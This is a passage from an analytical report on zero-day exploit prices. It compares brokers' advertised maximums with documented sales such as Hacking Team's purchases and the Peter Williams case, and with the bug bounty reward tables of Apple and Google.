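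The sanctions probably did little to reduce demand, because Operation Zero sells only to Russian state and private customers. They mainly affect supply. An American researcher who sells to the firm now breaks sanctions law, and researchers elsewhere may worry about how their banks or future employers would react. An unfilled offer from Operation Zero is therefore weaker evidence that an exploit is expensive to produce than it was before the sanctions.

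Its latest listed price is also uncertain. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that Zelenyuk cut the $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, but it cites a TechCrunch article whose headline gives the new startup's offer as $20 million. The TrendAI report doesn't cover the firm. The broker's own announcement would be a better source for the figure.

### Prices growing 44 percent a year

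In *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers*, a paper for the 2022 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, Dellago, Simpson and Woods studied the maximum prices that brokers advertised. These rose by about 44 percent a year, according to the summary of their result in *Confirmed Historical Prices*. At that rate, prices double in 23 months, and a five-year-old price is too low by a factor of six.

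A simple calculation with one line from Zerodium's lists tests how stable such a rate is. If a price goes from P₀ to P₁ in t years, its annual growth is

g = (P₁/P₀)^(1/t) − 1

Zerodium's iOS offer rose from $500,000 in November 2015 to $2 million in January 2019, or roughly 55 percent a year. The same two prices give a lower growth rate if the end date is later. The offer was still $2 million in September 2019, and measuring to that date gives 44 percent. It was also $2 million on Zerodium's last known list, and measuring to January 2025, when the website closed, gives 16 percent.

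All three also treat "iOS" as one product. The most closely matched offers in the lists are the zero-click offers of $1.5 million in August 2017 and $2 million in January 2019, an increase of about 23 percent a year. That is a single price change over 17 months, so it shouldn't replace 44 percent as a general rate, but it suggests how much a headline rate can depend on which entries are compared.

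The increase in Zerodium's 2019 Android offer is harder to measure because sources give different earlier prices. SensorsTechForum says the offer rose from $200,000 the year before to $2.5 million, an increase of 1,150 percent. But Zerodium marked the $2.5 million line as a new entry, so the older price was for something else. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists Android at $2 million already in January 2019, which would make the increase 25 percent.

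New brokers can raise the averages too. Suppose one broker offers $1.5 million two years in a row, and a competitor offers $3 million in the second year. The highest price has doubled and the average has risen by half, although neither broker has raised its offer. Something close to this happened in 2018, when Crowdfense joined Zerodium in the market.

Even when a price list describes an item the same way from year to year, the product itself changes. An iPhone exploit in 2019 had to defeat protections that Apple had added since 2015. Demand can push up the price at the same time. In 2017, Bekrar attributed the high prices of messaging-app exploits both to strong demand from customers and to how little code the apps offer researchers to attack. The list doesn't show how much each contributed.

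The 44 percent rate is good evidence that brokers' advertised maximums rose very quickly in the years before 2022, and a good reason not to use an old list without checking it, but it is a poor forecast of later prices. If Crowdfense's 2018 figure of $3 million had grown at that rate, the company would have been offering about $27 million in April 2024. Its maximum for iOS was instead $7 million, which is growth of 15 percent a year, and it was the same two years later.

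### Why brokers publish their prices

Brokers used to keep their prices private (Fortune, 2016). "The first rule of [the] 0days biz is to never discuss prices publicly," Bekrar said when Zerodium published its prices.

One obvious reason for brokers to publish prices is to find sellers. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Tech Monitor (2022) that a talented researcher may have no contacts in any government, and a broker's website gives that person somewhere to go. SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits* quotes Zerodium's aim "to attract and encourage more" researchers. Within a year, the company raised its offer for an escape from VMware's ESXi from $100,000 to $200,000, and then to $500,000. ESXi is unlikely to have become five times harder to break in that time. A price set to recruit researchers mostly reflects how much the broker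 wants the exploit.

Brokers make temporary offers for the same purpose. Paganini's *Zerodium offers up to $500,000 for Linux Zero-Day exploits* describes the ones Zerodium made for Flash, the Tor Browser, Linux and other targets. A planner who compares a temporary price with an ordinary list price can mistake a short-lived shortage for a trend.

Customers also read the lists. Smeets said that brokers have "beautiful price lists" but that it is hard to know what they pay or manage to sell. He thinks they need to appear to have great buying and selling power. A government deciding whether to pay for a subscription can't inspect the broker's stock, but high advertised prices suggest that the best researchers bring their work to that broker first. Brokers therefore have a reason to inflate their most visible prices in particular.

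An extravagant offer also costs a broker very little. The broker pays only if somebody delivers an exploit that it decides meets its requirements, and the offer brings press coverage and perhaps some cheaper submissions. Operation Zero's maximum was $200,000 until early 2023. That September it announced a maximum of $20 million, a hundred times as much, which *Confirmed Historical Prices* classifies as marketing.

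A price list proves little about the firm that publishes it. IRIS C2, a company in Virginia, advertises $10,000 to $7 million for exploits and says it plans to attract the best researchers and hire them. Krebs on Security traced it to Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, who had previously set up fake intelligence companies and pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in 2022. The business behind IRIS C2 has registered as a federal contractor but doesn't appear to hold any direct government contracts. Its $7 million maximum matches the one Crowdfense lists for iOS, and a planner who didn't check the buyers would count the two as independent quotes.

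A broker's total spending gives some idea of how often it can pay its top prices. Bekrar told Kerner (2015) that Zerodium was spending at least $400,000 on exploits, and *Confirmed Historical Prices* gives a range of $400,000 to $600,000 a month. A single iOS exploit at the listed $500,000 would have taken about a month's spending, so either Zerodium was buying roughly one exploit a month or most of its sellers received far less than the top listed price.

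## Checking advertised prices against money actually paid

Zerodium's total spending suggests that most of its sellers received less than its top prices, but it doesn't show what anyone received for a particular exploit. A handful of records showing the prices of individual sales have become public since 2006. In the best documented sales, buyers paid between $39,000 and $900,000 for a single exploit, far less than the headline offers of $2 million to $20 million. However, those offers were mostly for other products, and at least two sellers agreed to a price above the nearest public offer.

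### How well a price is documented

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* ranks prices by the kind of evidence behind them, from most to least reliable, with an example of each:

| Evidence | Example | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Court record | Peter Williams, eight exploits: $1.3 million | Money the seller received |
| Leaked contract or invoice | Hacking Team's invoice to Sudan: €960,000 | Price of a spyware system |
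| Official statement | Mexico's payments to NSO Group: $61 million | Total of 31 spyware contracts |
| Reporting with named sources | FBI's payment to Azimuth: $900,000 | Price of getting into one iPhone |
| One outlet, unnamed sources | Saudi Arabia's payment to NSO Group: $55 million | Installation fee for spyware |
| Broker's offer | Operation Zero: $20 million | Advertised maximum |
| Forum listing | Exploit for a Fortinet firewall: $30,000 | Asking price |
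| Industry guess | Windows exploit in the 2012 *Forbes* chart: $60,000 to $120,000 | Range based on conversations |

The ranking helps a planner judge whether a deal took place on the reported terms, but not whether the sum reflects the cost of an exploit. The Sudanese, Mexican and Saudi sums are well documented, but they paid for complete spyware systems. Court-awarded damages can also be large, but they aren't prices. The punitive damages that a jury awarded WhatsApp against NSO Group in 2025 aren't evidence of what an attack on WhatsApp costs, whether one uses the original $167 million or the $4 million to which the judge later reduced it.

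The compilation is a useful guide to the documents, but it contains mistakes. It lists Charlie Miller's sale of a Linux flaw under "Court-Confirmed and Government-Disclosed Sales", although the evidence is Miller's own account. It dates the sale to 2007, the year Miller published that account, but he wrote that the buyer paid in September 2006. It also places the flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, while Miller wrote that it was in a daemon, a program that runs in the background.

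A seller's own account can still be good evidence. Miller gave dates and amounts, had nothing left to sell, and described the sale as a partial failure. A broker who tells a journalist about a record deal has more reason to exaggerate.

### Three prices for one Linux flaw

Miller found the flaw in the summer of 2005 and spent a year arguing with the National Security Agency, a former employer, over whether it was classified. The agency cleared it for release on 27 July 2006. A friend whose company had more government contacts offered it to several agencies for a 10 percent commission.

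One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that Miller suspected the price was too low. But the deal depended on the exploit working against a particular version of Linux, and it didn't yet. Miller handed over the exploit on 11 August so that the buyer could try to adapt it.

Two weeks later the buyer was still testing, and Miller was getting nervous. He posted a hash of the exploit, a short code computed from its contents, on a public mailing list so he could later prove he had it first. On 28 August he accepted an offer of $50,000, to be paid whether or not the exploit worked on the required version.

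The two deals had the same expected value if the exploit had a 62.5 percent chance of working on that version ($50,000 divided by $80,000). Miller may have thought the chance was lower, and he may also have accepted less because the buyer already had the exploit and he had no money. Either way, the price of the same flaw varied by a factor of eight within about a month, although the software was no easier or harder to break. A planner who wants to know what this buyer spent should use $50,000, because nobody paid the $80,000.

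Prices for the PowerPoint exploit that Miller later tried to sell for an acquaintance varied just as widely. Miller guessed that a government might pay $50,000 and a company $20,000. Offers started at $5,000, and the company that came closest to buying raised its bid from $8,000 to $12,000 before Miller learned of the patch. The $12,000 bid is sometimes useful as evidence of demand, but the company never paid it.

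People in the trade were quoting higher figures at the time. Adriel Desautels of the research group SnoSoft told Miller that a significant, reliable exploit was worth $125,000. *Confirmed Historical Prices* cites a 2008 *Computerworld* article that put the average sale at Netragard, Desautels's brokerage, at $17,000 to $18,000, with a single sale at $200,000. Both accounts can be true because the $125,000 was a price for the best work, and most of what researchers had to sell was worth much less. SnoSoft received about five submissions a day and brokered one or two high-quality deals a month, or roughly one for every hundred submissions.

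### What Hacking Team paid

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In 2015 a hacker leaked its emails, and Tsyrklevich (2015) used them to study how the company bought exploits. Many suppliers would deal only with governments, so Hacking Team bought mostly from small sellers with little reputation. According to Tech Monitor, it managed to buy only five zero-days in six years.

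*Confirmed Historical Prices* takes the individual amounts from Tsyrklevich. Hacking Team bought three Adobe Flash exploits from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian developer who remained free to sell them to others, for $45,000 in 2013, $40,000 in 2014 and $39,000 in 2015. Hacking Team also bought two exploits exclusively, after bargaining down the price of each. Netragard listed an Adobe Reader exploit at $100,000 and accepted $80,500. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked $150,000 for a Windows exploit that turned limited access into full control, and accepted $95,000.

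The five purchases cost $299,500 in total, an average of about $60,000 each. The compilation also lists a pair of exploits from Vulnerabilities Brokerage International at about $200,000. Including them would make seven purchases, but Tech Monitor counts five, so the $200,000 may be a quote that Hacking Team never accepted.

A planner can't apply the reductions of 20 and 37 percent to the lists that Zerodium or Crowdfense publish. Netragard was selling, and a seller starts high because it expects to come down. A broker's public list gives what a buyer will pay, and a buyer would normally start low and move up, although brokers have other reasons to advertise high figures.

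Hacking Team also paid in stages. For the first Flash exploit it owed Toropov half the price at the start and a quarter in each of the next two months. For the third, the split was 60, 20 and 20 percent. Tech Monitor reports that the company could cancel later payments if somebody discovered the exploit in use elsewhere.

The expected payment under such a contract is

E = U + s₁I₁ + s₂I₂

where U is the initial payment, I₁ and I₂ are the instalments, and s₁ and s₂ are the chances that each instalment is still due when its date arrives. Take an invented 5 percent chance each month that the exploit stops qualifying. Toropov's $45,000 contract is then worth $22,500 + 0.95 × $11,250 + 0.9025 × $11,250, or about $43,300. That is only 4 percent below the stated price, so a planner can more or less ignore staging when the payments end within two months. It matters much more when the contract runs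 for a year or when most of the money comes late.

Hacking Team also tried hiring a developer. Digital News Asia's *Hacking Team leaks*, quoting *Wired*, describes a one-year contract with Eugene Ching for $60,000, plus a $20,000 bonus for one exploit that could have sold for $80,000. *Wired* called the contract a bargain, but if Ching delivered nothing else that year, his salary and bonus together equaled the price the exploit could have sold for.

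Hacking Team's customers paid a different set of prices, because they were buying the use of exploits the company held. In early 2012 an Egyptian customer paid €58,000, about $73,000, for access to the company's exploit portal. For a government willing to buy from Hacking Team, the relevant cost was that access fee, not what the company had paid Toropov and others.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

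In March 2016 the FBI paid Azimuth Security, an Australian firm, to get into an iPhone 5C that had belonged to the man behind a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. Kim Zetter's article *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, in the newsletter Zero Day, credits Azimuth with the tool but gives no price. A 2021 *Washington Post* report, cited in *Confirmed Historical Prices*, puts the price at $900,000.

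Zerodium was offering $500,000 for an iOS exploit at the time, so the FBI appears to have paid almost twice the list price. But the two prices were for very different products. Zerodium wanted an exploit that could take over an iPhone remotely, while the FBI already had the phone and needed to get past its passcode. Zerodium was also buying to resell, whereas the FBI was the final user and dealt directly with the developer. And because the FBI needed the contents of that particular phone, the exploit's value to its buyer, v, was unusually high.

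Unlocking a phone costs much less per customer when many customers share the cost of development. In 2018 police could send a phone to the Israeli company Cellebrite and have it unlocked for $1,500. The American company Grayshift sold a box that could unlock 300 phones for $15,000, or $50 each. Those services didn't necessarily work on the same models, and a thief couldn't simply place an order. Still, the $900,000 figure would badly mislead a company that wants to know what a police force would spend to read a seized phone.

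### Eight stolen exploits

Peter Williams worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools to the United States and close allies. *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), the US Department of Justice's charging document, accuses him of stealing eight trade secrets for a Russian buyer, seven between April 2022 and June 2025 and another that summer. He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026. The US Treasury confirmed that day that the buyer was Operation Zero, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

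People who cite the Williams case disagree about the price, partly because the official announcement contains two figures. *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, reports that the contracts were worth up to $4 million and that Williams received $1.3 million.

Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) gives the terms of several contracts, taken from a court document, the Statement of Offense. Williams signed the first in April 2022, under the name John Taylor, for about $240,000. Operation Zero promised to pay more once it had confirmed that the exploit worked, and more for updates. In December 2023 Williams signed a contract for $2 million. In June 2025 he agreed to sell the last item for $500,000, with $300,000 due first, then two payments of $100,000 each.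 He also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

These three contracts come to $2.74 million. If the total for all eight was about $4 million, the other five averaged roughly $250,000.

### The Williams average and the $20 million offer

The $1.3 million for eight exploits averages $162,500 each. Operation Zero's highest advertised price was $20 million, or 123 times as much. The two numbers measure different things, although *Confirmed Historical Prices* treats the gap between them as the most important data point in exploit pricing.

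The $20 million price was for a zero-click full chain on iOS or Android. Williams sold what prosecutors call exploit components, but they have never said which software the components attacked. Trenchant sold complete tools as well as individual parts. Some of the eight components may have been worth $20 million only when combined with several others, or may have had nothing to do with phones.

Comparing the $1.3 million with the $20 million also means comparing money received with the price in a contract that nobody is known to have signed. The gap is much smaller when contract values are compared. The average Williams contract was worth about $500,000, or one fortieth of the maximum offer, and the largest was worth a tenth of that offer.

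Much of the contract money seems never to have reached Williams. FBI agents confronted him in August 2025, before the last payment of $100,000 was due. If he received $1.3 million in all, including $300,000 for the last item, he received $1 million for the other seven, so Operation Zero can't have paid more than half of the $2 million contract. Some of the rest may have depended on support that Williams didn't provide, or on exploits that stopped working. However, Zero Day points out that the court papers describe the $1.3 million as upfront payments and leave open whether he received anything else.

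The theft's effect on the price is unclear. Williams hadn't paid to develop the exploits, so he could profit at prices that wouldn't have covered a legitimate developer's costs. He also couldn't offer them to Trenchant's usual customers. On the other hand, prosecutors say he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market, and nobody has shown that the firm knew the exploits were stolen. Williams's lawyer told the court that he sold only the products he thought least likely to cause harm. If that is true, they may have been among the cheaper ones.

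The Statement of Offense makes one direct comparison with advertised prices, describing the $2 million contract as "consistent with a public bug bounty" that Operation Zero announced in September 2023. The announcement covered payouts from $200,000 to $20 million, so almost any large contract would have been consistent with it. The contract does show that Operation Zero was willing to sign a seven-figure deal, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole price list as advertising.

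Williams told the FBI that two of the eight items were worth about $35 million to Trenchant, and prosecutors asked for that amount in restitution. The judge ordered $10 million on top of the $1.3 million already agreed, Zero Day reports. The $35 million and $10 million figures are estimates of lost business, probably from several customers, so neither is the price of an exploit. One of the two items was the exploit that Operation Zero had agreed to buy for $240,000 plus later payments. An attacker who can recruit an insider may therefore get an exploit for a small fraction of its value to its owner.

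### Some sellers got more than the list price

When Williams signed the $240,000 contract, Operation Zero's advertised maximum was still $200,000. Hacking Team's purchases allow a few more comparisons with advertised prices, using the nearest offers on Zerodium's first price list, from November 2015.

| Exploit | Agreed price | Nearest public offer | Agreed price ÷ offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, full control from limited access, exclusive | $95,000 | $50,000 (Zerodium) | 1.9 |
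| Williams's first sale, 2022 | $240,000 | $200,000 (Operation Zero) | 1.2 |
| Adobe Reader, exclusive | $80,500 | $80,000 (Zerodium) | 1.0 |
| Adobe Flash, not exclusive, 2015 | $39,000 | $80,000 (Zerodium) | 0.5 |
| Williams's largest contract, 2023 | $2 million | $20 million (Operation Zero) | 0.1 |

None of these matches is exact. Zerodium wanted exclusive rights to the Flash exploit, while Toropov kept the right to sell his to other buyers, which probably explains much of the price difference. The Windows sale was the year before Zerodium published its list. Even so, the ratios range from a tenth to almost two, and the high ones come from ordinary products for which the broker wasn't seeking publicity.

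A planner therefore has no basis for a standard discount on list prices. The top offer for an expensive phone exploit chain may be many times what most sellers receive, while a buyer in a hurry may have to pay more than the list price for a more routine exploit.

### Who gets the difference

Broker commissions of 10 to 17 percent are too small to account for a gap of ten or a hundred times.

The planner needs to know whether the buyer or the developer pays the broker's fee. If a broker takes 15 percent out of a $250,000 sale, the buyer spends $250,000 and the developer keeps $212,500. If the broker adds the same fee on top, as the former broker Maor Shwartz did, the buyer spends $287,500 and the developer keeps $250,000. An estimate of attack cost should use the amount the buyer spends, while an estimate of whether developers can make a living should use the amount they keep.

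These percentages apply only to brokers who arrange sales. Operation Zero resells what it buys at prices it doesn't disclose. The Treasury says the firm passed some of Williams's tools to at least one unauthorised user, but nobody outside the deal knows what that user paid. The user could have paid more than Williams received, or less if the firm sold to several customers.

In one spyware deal in Ghana, a local reseller agreed to pay NSO Group $5.5 million for a system and to charge the country's communications authority $8 million, a markup of 45 percent. A court later jailed three former officials over the deal, so the markup may not have been a normal commercial margin.

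### The sales that stay secret

Almost every price in this section became public because something went wrong. Hacking Team failed to protect its email, Williams got caught, and Miller published his story because he thought the market treated sellers badly. A developer who has sold to the same government for ten years without trouble leaves no public record of the prices paid.

The known prices are probably too low as a guide to the best exploits, because leaks and prosecutions have mostly exposed weaker traders. Hacking Team couldn't buy from many of the established suppliers, Miller had never sold an exploit to a government before, and Williams was selling stolen exploits. Brokers like to publicise their largest deals, which biases the known prices upward, but probably not by enough to offset this. San Bernardino is the only one of these sales in which a leading developer sold its own work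 to a government, and it brought the highest price.

Unsold exploits, which were half the finished work of one group that spoke to Ablon and Bogart, leave no price either.

The sample is also tiny. Miller's sale, Hacking Team's five purchases, the FBI's payment and the money Williams received add up to about $2.5 million over nearly two decades. The National Security Agency alone budgeted $25.1 million for secret purchases of software vulnerabilities in 2013, according to a document leaked by Edward Snowden. *Confirmed Historical Prices* found no confirmed purchases for Iran or North Korea.

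The compilation estimates that the agency's budget paid for 100 to 600 exploits that year. It divides the budget by assumed prices of $40,000 to $250,000, so the estimate can't be used to check those prices.

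## Reading bug bounties and hacking-contest prizes

Exploit buyers rarely reveal what they paid, but software makers publish their reward tables, and Google lists its payments for many individual Chrome flaws. These figures are good evidence of what researchers will accept for reporting a flaw, but weaker evidence of an attacker's costs, because software makers and brokers buy different products, and makers often change their rewards for reasons unrelated to their software's security.

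### What the money buys

Bounty programmes differ in how much proof they require. According to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Google rewards only the first report it can reproduce, and pays nothing if its own testing tools find the flaw within 48 hours. The researcher can add a working exploit later, usually within six weeks, for a potentially higher reward. Apple requires a working exploit for the maximum reward in any category. In many categories the exploit must also capture a Target Flag, a marker in the operating system that proves how much control the exploit gained.

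A researcher who reports a bug for a bounty doesn't have to maintain an exploit for it. Google normally makes Chrome bug reports public 14 weeks after the fix. It doesn't reward reports that come through a broker, so a researcher has to choose between the bounty and a broker.

Brokers generally offer more than bounty programs. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a Chrome chain, six times Google's maximum, and $7 million for an iOS chain, three and a half times Apple's. The Chrome team accepts that brokers may pay more, but it offers public credit, contact with its engineers, the freedom to publish and the knowledge that nobody bought the flaw to spy on dissidents. Pesoli and colleagues add that bounties give researchers a legal market. Bounty payments can be slow, though. Google decides on a Chrome reward only after fixing the flaw, then takes another week or two to pay. Apple now confirms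 rewards before the fix if the report uses Target Flags.

A researcher may sensibly take the smaller sum. Suppose a broker offers a price p for a finished exploit. Turning a laboratory demonstration into that product costs a further e, and there is a chance a that it passes the broker's tests before someone else reports the flaw. If r is again the extra amount that the researcher wants for the risk and trouble of the deal, the broker's offer beats a bounty of b only when

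a(p − r) − e > b

In this example, p is Crowdfense's $1.5 million and the other values are invented: r is $100,000, a is 40 percent and e is $300,000. The broker's offer is then worth $260,000 to the researcher, about the same as Google's $250,000 bounty. If the researcher has already finished the exploit and is sure it will pass, the broker's offer is worth $1.4 million, far more than the bounty.

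Makers therefore do best by buying flaws early. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* recommends that they pay according to how hard a flaw is to find, regardless of the protections that make it hard to exploit. A researcher who earns several hundred thousand dollars a year from finding flaws alone would lose income by spending a month or two on a reliable exploit. Apple does the opposite. Under changes that took effect in November 2025, it puts most of the money into complete exploit chains and keeps the rewards for single components proportionally small. Its top reward is therefore closer to the price of an attack, while an ordinary Chrome bounty is closer to the price of finding a flaw.

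### The reward tables

The Android amounts and the Chrome chain reward below come from SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, which covers changes Google made in spring 2026. The reward for a Chrome memory write comes from Gangwar (2026), *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*. The Linux kernel figures come from Google (2022), and those for KVM, the part of Linux that runs isolated virtual machines, come from Google (2024). Google may have changed the kernel and KVM rewards since then. The newest entry comes from Arghire (2026), *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*.

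| Target | What the researcher must show | Maximum | Previous maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Zero-click chain | $2 million | $1 million |
| Apple | One-click chain | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Apple | Attack by radio from nearby | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Apple | Attack on a locked device in hand | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Android | Zero-click attack on the Titan M security chip, with persistence | $1.5 million | $1 million |
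| Android | The same without persistence | $750,000 | $500,000 |
| Chrome | Full chain | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Chrome | Controlled write to memory | $20,000 | Not comparable |
| Linux kernel (2022) | Single exploit | $91,337 | $50,337 |
| KVM (2024) | Full escape from a virtual machine | $250,000 | $99,999 |
| Google Cloud (Nov 2026) | Full administrative control | $250,000 | New |

Bounties, like brokers' prices, vary greatly with small differences in what an attack achieves. Apple pays up to $2 million for a zero-click attack that reaches the kernel, but only $350,000 for one that stops in user space, where ordinary programs run. Bonuses for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional set of extra protections, or for finding flaws in test versions can raise the top reward above $5 million, not far below Crowdfense's offer.

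Google runs its KVM programme, kvmCTF, as a permanent hacking contest. Participants reserve a time slot, attack a machine that Google has set up and capture a flag as proof. Partial results also earn prizes: $100,000 for writing anywhere in the host's memory, $50,000 for reading anywhere in it and $20,000 for a denial-of-service attack. According to SecurityWeek, the prizes can't be combined, so someone who uses a memory write to escape the virtual machine completely receives only the $250,000 for the escape.

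A similar contest, kernelCTF, covers the Linux kernel, including the version in Google's system for running containers (packaged programs that share one kernel). One version of Google's rules offers $21,000 for an exploit on that system, or half that if the exploit relies on either of two optional kernel features. The higher figure is the right one for a company that has switched both features off. Usually only the first successful entry against each version of the system wins. A claimed prize therefore proves that one team had an exploit, but a second team with an equally good one may have earned nothing and left no record.

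### Maximum, typical and total payouts

Most researchers earn far less than the maximum. The best figures are in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study by a mostly Google team with access to the company's private records. It covers the programme for Google's own services, which is separate from those for Chrome and Android. Until July 2024, that programme offered up to $31,337 and paid an average of $1,507 per flaw. Google then raised the maximum to $101,010, and the average rose to $4,175. The average was about 5 percent of the maximum before the change and 4 percent after it.

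Apple paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers between 2020 and the autumn of 2025, an average of about $44,000 each in total. It said it had paid $500,000 for each of several reports and mentioned no larger payment, although its maximum was $1 million.

According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, the company paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, an average of about $24,000 each. The review also gives figures for four invitation-only live hacking events. One, on Google's cloud services, produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report. The other three averaged between $4,900 and $5,700 per report. Since the participants were hand-picked, these averages are a fair guide to what skilled people earn for a typical report.

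Total payouts are mainly useful for judging how much work a programme attracts. If a good researcher expects $200,000 a year, Google's $17 million would support about 85 people working full time across all its products, far fewer than the thousands of experts a planner might imagine searching every product for flaws.

### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

Wang and colleagues used the July 2024 increase to measure how money affects the supply of reports. They studied 957 flaws that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024, and compared them with 367 flaws from two Google programmes whose reward tables hadn't changed. They left out flaws found through special grants and live events.

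The study's main measure is the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the number of flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means doubling the payment doubles the number of flaws reported. The monthly counts for the top tier, which covers products whose failure would have a global impact, are calculated from the percentages in the study.

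| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

When rewards rose sharply, researchers reported only slightly more flaws overall but far more of the most valuable ones. The elasticity for the most valuable flaws is very uncertain because it is based on roughly six reported in 18 months and 20 in the next six months.

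The money may not have caused all of this. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 found one for top-tier flaws but no clear one in the total. The total also no longer rose when Wang and colleagues excluded flaws in Google Cloud, which got its own well-publicised programme that October, though the most valuable categories still grew. The average payment rose by 76 percent in the two comparison programmes, even though their reward tables stayed the same. Evidently, an average payment can change a lot just because researchers report a different mix of flaws, so any elasticity based on it is less exact than it looks.

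The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive, and established researchers turned to the most valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that incidental researchers report what they happen to notice and care little about the size of the reward, while professionals go where the pay is best. Some of the professionals may have come from other companies' programmes, but the study couldn't measure this, or whether any of them would otherwise have sold to brokers.

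Within six months of the increase, researchers had found about 20 top-tier flaws, for at most about $101,000 each unless bonuses applied. They had hardly ever reported such flaws before, probably because looking for them hadn't been worth a professional's time, even though the flaws were within reach. The lack of reports could therefore have misled anyone estimating attack costs in June 2024 into concluding that these flaws cost far more than $31,337 to find.

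### Rewards that researchers keep claiming, and rewards that keep rising

If several unrelated researchers claim the same reward, people like them can probably produce that kind of result for less than the reward. SecurityWeek reported that in one 2025 Chrome release, Google paid two researchers $50,000 each for flaws in V8, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Google has also paid Chrome's $250,000 maximum at least twice, to a researcher known as Micky (Paganini, 2025, *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward*) and to the security company XBOW (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*).

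Given these payments, a Chrome sandbox escape is unlikely to cost millions of dollars to find. An attacker would also have to pay e, the cost of making the exploit reliable, and would need a new flaw after each fix.

A drop in claims is harder to interpret, because the maker may be finding flaws before outside researchers do. SecurityWeek reported that in one 2026 update to Chrome 148, an outside researcher earned $25,000 for a critical flaw, but Google had found 12 others itself.

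In the rising auction that Schechter and Ozment described, the reward increases because nobody has claimed it. Software makers can have other motives for raising rewards, so a series of increases may not be such an auction. Google first announced a $99,999 prize for a KVM escape and had raised it to $250,000 by the contest's launch in June 2024, so the increase couldn't have been a response to failed attempts in the contest. When Google raised its Linux kernel rewards in 2022, it also began paying at least $20,000 for exploits of flaws that someone else had already reported, provided they used a new technique. Google wanted to learn how attackers work, and it could do that by studying a second exploit for a known flaw.

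Apple said it doubled its top reward because new protections had made exploits harder to develop and because it wanted more research on the routes that real spyware uses. It lowered rewards for routes that attackers seldom use, so those cuts don't mean the routes had become easier to exploit.

Android's top reward barely changed for years. Security Affairs' *Google will pay up to $1.5m for full chain RCE for Android* shows that the maximum for the Titan M chip was already $1 million in 2019, with a possible 50 percent bonus for test versions of Android. It was still $1 million just before the 2026 increase. This doesn't show that the chip was equally hard to attack throughout those years, because Google may have had no reason to revisit the amount.

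A reward increase is most informative when the planner can see what followed. If reports arrive soon afterwards, as they did in Wang and colleagues' data, the old reward was too low to attract people who could already do the work. If the reward doubles and nobody submits a report for several years, the case that the target is expensive to attack becomes much stronger.

### Rewards that nobody has claimed

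In the autumn of 2025, Apple set a reward of $100,000 for a complete bypass, without any action by the user, of Gatekeeper, which checks software before a Mac runs it. It set a reward of $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud, its online storage. Apple said no one had yet demonstrated either.

The failures Apple reported happened under its old rewards, so they can support a floor on the cost of breaking into iCloud only at the old level, not at the new $1 million. Evidence for the new rewards began to accumulate in November 2025.

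The strength of that evidence depends on how many qualified people try and whether they would report a success. Suppose the target can in fact be broken for less than the reward. Let n be the number of qualified people who try, u the chance that each succeeds and m the chance that a successful one reports the result instead of selling or keeping it. The chance that the reward still goes unclaimed is

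(1 − um)ⁿ

With u at 10 percent, it works out as follows:

| People who try | Everyone who succeeds reports it | Half sell it or keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 percent | 86 percent |
| 20 | 12 percent | 36 percent |

A planner might start out thinking it equally likely that the target is within reach or that nobody can break it for that money. If 20 people have tried, and all would have reported a success but none has, the planner should be 89 percent confident that the target is out of reach. If only three have tried, and each was as likely to sell a success elsewhere as to report it, that confidence should be 54 percent, barely above the initial 50 percent.

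Makers seldom publish n, the number of people who looked for a flaw. Apple's 800 paid researchers worked on products ranging from watches to browsers, and the figure leaves out everyone who tried and failed. For Gatekeeper, n is probably fairly large, because anyone with a Mac can study it at home and it had been in the bounty programme since 2020. Far fewer people can study iCloud thoroughly, because Apple controls the servers and their code. The lack of reports about Gatekeeper is therefore better evidence than a lack of reports about iCloud, although an attacker who can persuade somebody to click doesn't need the kind of bypass that Apple was asking for.

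The value of m varies just as much. Apple said that the only system-level attacks on iOS it sees in real use come from spyware that costs millions of dollars to develop. The people who build these attacks could try for Apple's top reward but evidently have better-paying customers, so even years without a claim would prove little. For a product that brokers don't list and few governments want to attack, m is probably close to 1, and an unclaimed reward is stronger evidence.

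Google's new $250,000 reward for taking over its cloud had been open for about a month by early December 2026, which is too short to draw any conclusion from a lack of claims.

### AI-written reports and the rewards of 2026

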